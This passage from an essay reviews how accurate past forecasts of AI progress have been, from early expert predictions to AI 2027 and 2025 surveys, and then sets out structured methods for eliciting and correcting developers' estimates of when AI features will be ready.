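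They also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The finding about experts turned out to be a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet, and both of them agree. The column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. An expert who gave an argument could be counted as a non-expert, and a non-expert who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were each in both groups.

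Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them. The last column of the table comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the collection that removes duplicates and cuts the 95 predictions to 65. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | Expect AI in 10–25 years | Expect it in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
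|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are small, and the last two medians are each based on only six people, but their predictions clearly differ. People trying to build general AI expected it 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. This could be because they knew more, or because optimists choose that work. We can't yet tell which, because none of the four median dates has arrived.

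AI Impacts also found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than these public statements. People with a surprising view are more likely to publish it, so a collection of published predictions will probably look more optimistic than the field is.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like all the others, which suggested that newer predictions had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this is weak evidence. A prediction from 1970 that allowed 100 years can't have failed yet, so failed predictions should have allowed less time than average. If they look like all the others, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones in some way. AI Impacts' overall guess, in *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, is that AI predictions are less reliable than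 many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

Armstrong and Sotala's reasons for expecting poor forecasts don't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts judge best when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but people who predict human-level AI get almost no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from hard work and money, which they call "grind", from progress that requires insight. Studios can predict a video game's release reasonably well, despite the creative work involved, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A date for advanced AI is therefore much more believable if the forecaster can show that only grind remains.

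### Recent claims by companies and their staff

Recent predictions are easier to score because many of them cover only a year or two. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata judges 11 predictions about 2025. Eight overestimated AI and one underestimated it. jessicata warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the near future mostly expect AI to be impressive.

The table includes jessicata's verdicts on Musk, Amodei and kimmonismus.

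| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False, but disputed |
| kimmonismus, an online commentator, 2025 | With six more months of improvement, the AI agent Manus "will replace 50% of all white collar jobs" | Within 6 months | False |
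| Julian Schrittwieser, AI researcher, 2025 | Models will be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Depends on the measure |
| OpenAI | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not yet due |

Amodei's claim is hard to score because he didn't specify which code he meant. jessicata considered code that large technology companies had accepted, rather than all the code in the world, because a short script can generate millions of useless lines. The AI share of that accepted code was probably below 90%. A commenter thought Amodei meant economically useful code, since he was talking about jobs, but Amodei was probably wrong on that reading too. Even at Anthropic, the company's own figure in 2026 was 80%, more than a year after he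 predicted 90% within six months. But he was right that AI would soon write most of the code at some companies, and dismissing his claim entirely would have been a larger mistake.

The code share is also a weak measure of AI's effect on research. Someone could have predicted Anthropic's 80% exactly and still been far off about how much AI speeds up the company's progress.

In 2025 Musk replaced his prediction with a similar one, saying that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". A forecaster who always says "next year" will eventually be right if the technology arrives, so we should also count the predictions that failed.

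Schrittwieser predicted a precise figure, eight hours, but didn't say how to measure it or how often the model has to succeed. Naam's figures for OpenAI meet the prediction on benchmarks (about nine hours) but fall short of it on real research tasks (16 minutes).

OpenAI set its own goal and deadline for its research intern, then judged for itself whether it had met them. The result is some evidence that OpenAI can plan its work about 12 months ahead, but a test that outsiders had agreed on beforehand would have been much stronger.

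Anthropic's forecast is unusually bold for a company. It describes systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks. One of jessicata's commenters notes that this doesn't require Nobel-level discoveries, which take people years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of such systems arriving on time at about 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with earlier milestones to check would have been better. OpenAI's expectation that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 is less risky for the company but also less useful, because almost any new result could count.

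### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

A survey avoids some of the selection bias in published claims because everyone answers the same questions. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran one in late 2024 and early 2025, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

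| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software faults | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
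| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was off by as much as 20 points. Some respondents had expected companies not to publish high scores on a security test, because such scores would bring more scrutiny.

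The forecasters were less accurate about what AI would do outside the tests. Revenue was nearly twice their forecast, even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Part of the error came from an outdated starting point, since the $4.7 billion included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Tripling the correct total of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual revenue. But they overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, so not all their forecasts were too low.

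The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Events given a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so the last forecast isn't clearly a mistake. But by squared error, the three forecasts together did slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its rules.

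Expert panels have made larger errors by underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs long-term forecasting studies, concluded that its experts underestimated progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI mentions a study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) greatly underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work. The AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and had mostly volunteered through its newsletter and social media, which may be why they predicted benchmark results more accurately.

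People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later, which may be the most important result for takeoff. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores, but the difference in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think they are weak evidence that machines can replace people, so we can't use forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks to decide whose view of takeoff to trust.

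### AI 2027, behind schedule and then ahead

The *AI 2027* scenario makes enough dated predictions for its writers to grade it. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that its dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they added detail knowing it would make the story as a whole less likely. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021 for the years up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of its first four years. That verdict comes from one of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, and people are more likely to remember a scenario that went well.

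In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the AI 2027 scenario with events. Averaged over categories, progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but the project preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The writers had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now estimate a lead of no more than two months.

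The accuracy of the scenario's prediction for METR's time horizon depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published graph, which contained an error.

AI's contribution to research was also behind the scenario's schedule, mainly because the writers had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. At the end of 2025, they thought AI was helping about as much as they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates and said it felt "somewhat more confident". Three months later, after METR's assessment, it put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

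The 65% and the five months are compatible, because the first averages benchmarks, revenue, computing power and several other measures over 2025, while the second concerns only how much AI was speeding up progress in late 2026. But that speed-up matters most for a takeoff, and within about a year and a half the forecasters first overestimated how much AI was helping, then expected it to help less than METR's figures imply.

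### Medians that move

Researchers' forecasts in large surveys have also changed quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. The even-odds date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which may explain much of the change. A single year of progress does not remove 13 extra years of work, so the earlier forecasts must have been very uncertain, the later ones must have overreacted, or both.

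Kokotajlo's own dates have moved even further. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his medians for general AI:

| When he gave the forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |

The first two are rough, because he had given only a probability for 2040. A good forecaster revises when evidence arrives, but the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable, so a long run in one direction suggests he reacted too little at first. The later revisions went both ways. By early 2026 his median for fully automated coding was 2029, and by November he thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

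Other forecasters also moved their timelines later before the latest evidence came out. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of early automation because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. Full automation of AI research before 2028 now seemed to need a breakthrough well above the existing trend. That was a sensible reading of the evidence at the time. METR's finding a year later doesn't prove it wrong, since AI hasn't fully automated research, but it does show that conclusions drawn from one year of progress can quickly become outdated.

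### Nobody has a record on takeoff

Forecasters do best on benchmarks, where the test stays the same and recent scores show a trend. Predictions of features are harder to score because companies can choose what counts as an automated intern or as AI-written code. Effects in the world also depend on customers, laws and other companies, and forecasts of these effects have missed by large factors in both directions. Forecasts of how long takeoff will take have no track record, because no AI system has yet gone from improving itself to clearly superhuman capability.

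Simon and Good were wrong about when human-level AI would arrive, which is a separate question from how long a takeoff lasts, so their failures don't fill this gap. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Even if both are right about the year in which coding is automated, at least one of them could be wrong by a factor of two or more about how long superintelligence takes to follow.

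In *AI 2027*, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence takes about a year. Its forecasters later adjusted that figure using their grade for the 2025 predictions, which put progress at 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate the step would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The adjustment assumes that progress will fall short of the forecast by the same proportion when AI does the research as it did in 2025, when people still did most of it. The pace of takeoff depends on the returns to research and the supply of compute for experiments, and a year of benchmark scores and revenue is weak evidence about either.

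## How should one ask developers for dates, and correct what they say?

It is better to ask developers for dates on features they expect to finish fairly soon, measure how far off those dates usually are, and build longer forecasts from the corrected answers. AI companies finish features often, so forecasters can check these dates against what happened. They can't do this with takeoff forecasts, because there are no earlier takeoffs to compare them with.

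### How to ask

The steps below are for a company, or an outside group such as METR, that wants to know when a list of planned features will be ready.

1. Define each feature by a test that an outsider could run. OpenAI decided for itself whether it had built an "automated research intern". There would be much less to argue about if the system had to find 18 of 20 faults that outsiders had hidden in its training code. With a loose definition, even people who have seen the same evidence can disagree, as METR and Anthropic did about the company's early warning threshold.
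2. Say how much help from AI the estimate should assume. Otherwise each developer will assume a different amount, and nobody will be able to correct the answers afterwards.
3. Leave out any target date, any budget and anyone's earlier answer. Telling people to ignore a number doesn't work, so they shouldn't hear it. The wording should also be neutral. METR advised Anthropic to stop presenting its staff survey as a way to rule a danger out.
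4. Have everyone write down an estimate privately before any discussion. If people speak first, the first number anchors the rest, and junior staff may not want to contradict a manager.
5. Ask for the lowest and highest plausible times before the best guess. People who start from a best guess may not move far enough from it in either direction. Then ask how sure they are that the true time lies in the range, and let them give any percentage.
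6. Put the question in two forms to different people. Half of them say when the feature will pass its test, and the other half say how likely it is to pass by each of several widely spaced dates. A single date would act as an anchor. If the two groups disagree, the uncertainty is probably larger than either group thinks.
7. Ask how long the developer's last few similar features took, and check the answers against records. The developer should then explain how this experience affects the new estimate, because making that connection is what removed the optimism in Buehler and colleagues' experiments.
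8. Discuss the reasons behind the estimates, then collect a second private estimate. Someone with an unusually high figure may know about work that everyone else forgot. Because the second answer is also private, people can change their minds without embarrassment, or refuse to.
9. Keep every estimate, and score it when the feature passes its test. The most useful scores are the actual time divided by the estimated time, and whether the range contained the result. Cancelled features belong in the record too. The scores shouldn't affect anyone's pay, since that gives people a reason to pad their estimates.

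A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) shows why each form of a question should go to a separate group. Three of its questions were about how much AI had increased the value of each person's work. One asked how many months people would have needed without AI to match what they had delivered in the past month. Another asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI, which should be roughly one divided by the first answer. The two sets of answers differed noticeably. People who see several versions of a question may, as METR points out, guess that someone will compare their answers and adjust them to fit, whereas people who see only one version can't.

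Checking extreme answers against actual work also helps. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of ten or more. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. AI agents clearly seemed to be doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and even there METR suspected that the quantity of output had risen more than its value.

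METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues' productivity gains. This seems sensible for dates too, since developers judge the uncertainty in other people's estimates better than in their own. But a manager who has promised investors a date is a poor choice, even if they are well placed to know.

### Which method suits a group?

The *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is one of several established methods that include some of these steps. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A coordinator then shows them a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and they answer again, usually for two or more rounds. This prevents a senior or talkative person from dominating. However, people may move their answers towards the middle just because other people's answers are there, so agreement doesn't show that the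 group is right.

In *planning poker*, which many software teams use, everyone chooses a card showing their estimate, and they all reveal their cards at once. The people with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons, and the team repeats the process until it agrees. Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen (2007), in *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker*, tried this on half the tasks in a real software project. The groups' agreed estimates were less optimistic and more accurate than the average of their members' individual estimates for the same tasks.

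Individual experts estimated the other half of the tasks in the usual way, and their estimates were about as accurate as those from planning poker. In both halves, the typical task took as long as expected. So discussion was better than averaging, but the study doesn't show that a group was better than one person who knew the work. It also covered only one project, where estimates were already good, so planning poker could be more or less useful for an AI feature that nobody has built before.

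The *IDEA protocol* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is closest to the procedure above. Hemming describes it in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. A varied group of experts first study the problem separately and give private estimates. They see how their answers compare, discuss them with a facilitator, and give a second anonymous estimate. The organisers then combine the second estimates. Unlike planning poker, the protocol doesn't require the experts to agree.

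Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 people with different levels of expertise into eight groups, which worked remotely, and later compared the judgements with what happened. They report that the protocol can improve judgements within ordinary limits on time and money. That is encouraging for software teams, though people forecasting a new kind of AI lack the long record of measurements available for a reef.

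Conservation projects rarely have money for the face-to-face meetings or trained facilitator that such protocols call for, according to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018). AI companies can afford both, but their best researchers may not want to give up an afternoon. It would make sense to use the full protocol for the few features that matter most and ask for written estimates on the rest.

Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions from their own field, for which the organisers know or will soon learn the true answers. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. With 20 questions, about one true answer should fall below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle bands, and one above the highest. An expert whose results are far from this pattern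 gets little or no weight. Among those who do well, experts who give narrower ranges get more weight, so nobody can get a high weight by giving uselessly wide ranges.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, looked at 33 applications of this model and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting by performance beat equal weights in all but one of the 33. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to score the results, which favours performance weighting. It is fairer to set the weights with some of the calibration questions and score the results on the others. An article in Resources reports such tests for 62 studies and concludes that performance weights still do better than equal weights.

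Even this test doesn't show how well the experts answered the questions the organisers cared about, because the true answers to those are rarely available. This problem would be severe for takeoff. A company could use its engineers' estimates for the last 20 features as calibration questions, and the weights would probably improve its forecast for the next ten. But an engineer who predicts new coding tools well may have no special insight into when AI will replace researchers.

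*Reference-class forecasting* estimates how long a project will take from the outcomes of similar past projects, called the reference class. If half of those projects took at least 1.3 times as long as planned, the forecaster multiplies the new estimate by 1.3 to get an even chance of finishing on time. For a 90% chance, the forecaster uses the ratio that only a tenth of the projects exceeded. This method corrects well for things that developers forget to list, because the past projects included those things too. Its weakness is that the result depends on which projects the forecaster chooses. A company could compare a new AI agent with ordinary software, where large overruns are a minority, or with attempts to build something entirely new, where they may be normal.

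No method is established as the best. Soares, Colson and colleagues compared five of them for health care decisions in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, because no prescriptive guidance existed. Reference-class forecasting corrects an estimate after people have given it, so a company can combine it with any of the group methods. The IDEA protocol followed by a correction based on the company's own records is probably a good default. Cooke's weights are worth adding once the company has scored enough estimates to tell which of its forecasters are better.

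### Counting AI's help once

Suppose developers estimate that a list of features would take people 24 months without help from AI, and their last features typically took 1.3 times as long as they had estimated. The corrected interval is

human-only estimate × past overrun ratio ÷ speed-up factor

Without AI, the work should take 24 × 1.3, or about 31 months. It would take about 16 months if AI doubled the pace of research, and about six if AI made it five times as fast. These figures assume a constant speed-up, but in a takeoff the speed-up would increase as the work advanced.

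The formula gives a forecast that is much too short if the developers have already counted AI's help. Suppose they expect a fivefold speed-up and estimate 4.8 months, which is 24 months divided by five. Multiplying by 1.3 gives the correct forecast of about six months. A forecaster who mistakes the 4.8 months for a human-only estimate would also divide by five and get about 1.2 months, or five weeks.

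The overrun ratio can hide the same mistake. Suppose a developer estimated ten months for an earlier feature, expecting no help from AI. Without AI, the work would have taken 16 months, but new AI tools arrived along the way and the developer finished in 13. The recorded ratio is 1.3, but the human-only ratio would have been 1.6. Anyone who multiplies by 1.3 and then divides by the full speed-up factor counts part of AI's help twice. To avoid this, a company should record which AI tools developers expected to use and which they actually used.

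Everyone also has to mean the same thing by a speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how many weeks of progress without AI would equal one week with it. In their no-AI case, researchers can still experiment on AI systems and use AI to generate training data, but they can't use AI to choose, write or run their experiments. They also use a fixed projection of the company's human staff. Otherwise, a company could raise its speed-up factor just by dismissing researchers.

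People's reports of how much faster they work don't meet this definition. In METR's survey, the median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Dividing the 31 corrected months by three gives ten, while dividing by 1.4 gives 22. The value estimates are closer to what a forecaster needs, but they still measure one person's work rather than a whole company's progress.

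Developers may soon be unable to estimate how long work would take without AI. In METR's second trial of AI tools, many were already holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and people who never work without it will forget how long tasks take that way. A forecaster can avoid the problem by asking how long the features would take with today's tools. If those tools double the pace, the 24 human-only months become an estimate of 12. For future AI that makes work five times as fast as people alone, the forecaster should then divide by 2.5, because the estimate already includes the doubling from today's tools. The result is 4.8 months before the correction for overruns, the same as dividing 24 by 5.

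### Why the median times don't add up

The 31-month figure has another problem, unrelated to AI. It adds up the typical time for each feature, which ignores the chance that one will run very late. The four features below are invented, and all have the same estimate to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Feature | Test | Human-only estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Finds faults | Finds 18 of 20 faults that outsiders have hidden in training code | 6 months |
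| Repeats experiments | Reproduces the main result of 16 of 20 papers that outsiders choose | 6 months |
| Remembers projects | Resumes work after 30 days and answers 45 of 50 questions about earlier decisions | 6 months |
| Chooses experiments | Picks the more useful of two experiments in 70 of 100 pairs whose results only outsiders know | 6 months |

Suppose the company's last five similar features took 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 3.0 times as long as their estimates. The middle ratio is 1.3, but the average is 1.6, so the four new features would take, on average, a total of 24 × 1.6, or about 38 months.

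A short simulation gives the whole range. For each new feature, it multiplies the estimate by one of the five past ratios, picked at random. It then adds the four times if one team builds the features one after another, or uses the longest of the four if separate teams build them in parallel, because the work ends when the slowest team finishes. It repeats this a few thousand times and sorts the results. This small example has only 625 equally likely combinations, so a spreadsheet can list them all, and the figures below are exact apart from rounding.

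| How the company does the work | Total from the median times | Chance of finishing by then | Median total from the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature after another | 31 months | 29% | 38 months |
| Two teams, two features each | 16 months | 19% | 23 months |
| Four teams, one feature each | 8 months | 13% | 18 months |

Working in parallel helps, but much less than the medians suggest. If each of four teams has a one-in-five chance of taking three times as long as planned, there is a 59% chance that at least one will. The whole list then takes 18 months, even if the other three teams finish in six. The benefit is smaller still if the teams compete for the same chips or one feature needs another to be finished first.

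When the team builds the features in sequence, 80% of the simulated totals fall between about 28 and 52 months. That range assumes that delays to the features are independent, but a single cause, such as a shortage of chips, may delay them all. If all four always had the same overrun ratio, the median total would be the sum of their medians, 31 months. But there would be a one-in-five chance of the work taking 72 months, compared with one in 625 if the delays were independent. The real situation is probably between these two cases, so it is worth running the simulation both ways.

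The simulation should also vary the speed-up factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland varied the human-only times in theirs, but didn't have time to include uncertainty about the speed-up factors. If factors of 2 and 5 are equally likely in the example, and the team builds the features in sequence, the middle 80% of results runs from about 6 to 23 months. The longest time in that range is almost four times the shortest, compared with less than twice in the human-only range. Better evidence about the speed-up would therefore narrow this forecast more than better estimates of the features.

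### Missing features and old ratios

A simulation can include only the features on the list, and developers may not know what else a superhuman AI researcher needs. Kokotajlo and Lifland accounted for this by estimating what might still be missing after AI becomes a superhuman coder. They gave a 15% chance that nothing would be missing. They gave a 25% chance that AI would need new training tasks that require no extra compute, which would take people about two years, and a 30% chance that it would need tasks that do require extra compute, which would take them about five. They gave the remaining 30% to an unsolved scientific problem, such as how to make AI learn from far less data, which would also take about five years. These numbers are guesses, but leaving out the missing work amounts to guessing that it will take no time, which is probably less accurate.

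If a company's feature lists in past projects usually grew from 10 items to 13 before the system worked, a new list of 10 will probably grow too. An overrun ratio for whole projects already includes this growth, but a ratio for individual features doesn't, so the forecaster has to know which kind the records contain. A list can also be too long, because AI systems sometimes gain several abilities from one new training method, and the company may then not need to build some of the features separately.

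The past ratios may stop applying once AI does most of the work. People run late because they forget tasks, wait for colleagues and underestimate how long it takes to fix mistakes. AI agents might avoid some of these delays but spend weeks on a result that turns out to be wrong. A ratio of 1.3 from past coding would also be of little use once most of the schedule is spent waiting for training runs.

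A company could watch for this by keeping separate ratios for features that people built and features that AI mostly built. If AI made the work much faster, new results would arrive sooner, so the company could update its ratios every month instead of every year. The ratios would work best for features similar to those it had just finished. A ratio from 20 coding features is much weaker evidence about the first AI system that chooses its own research projects.
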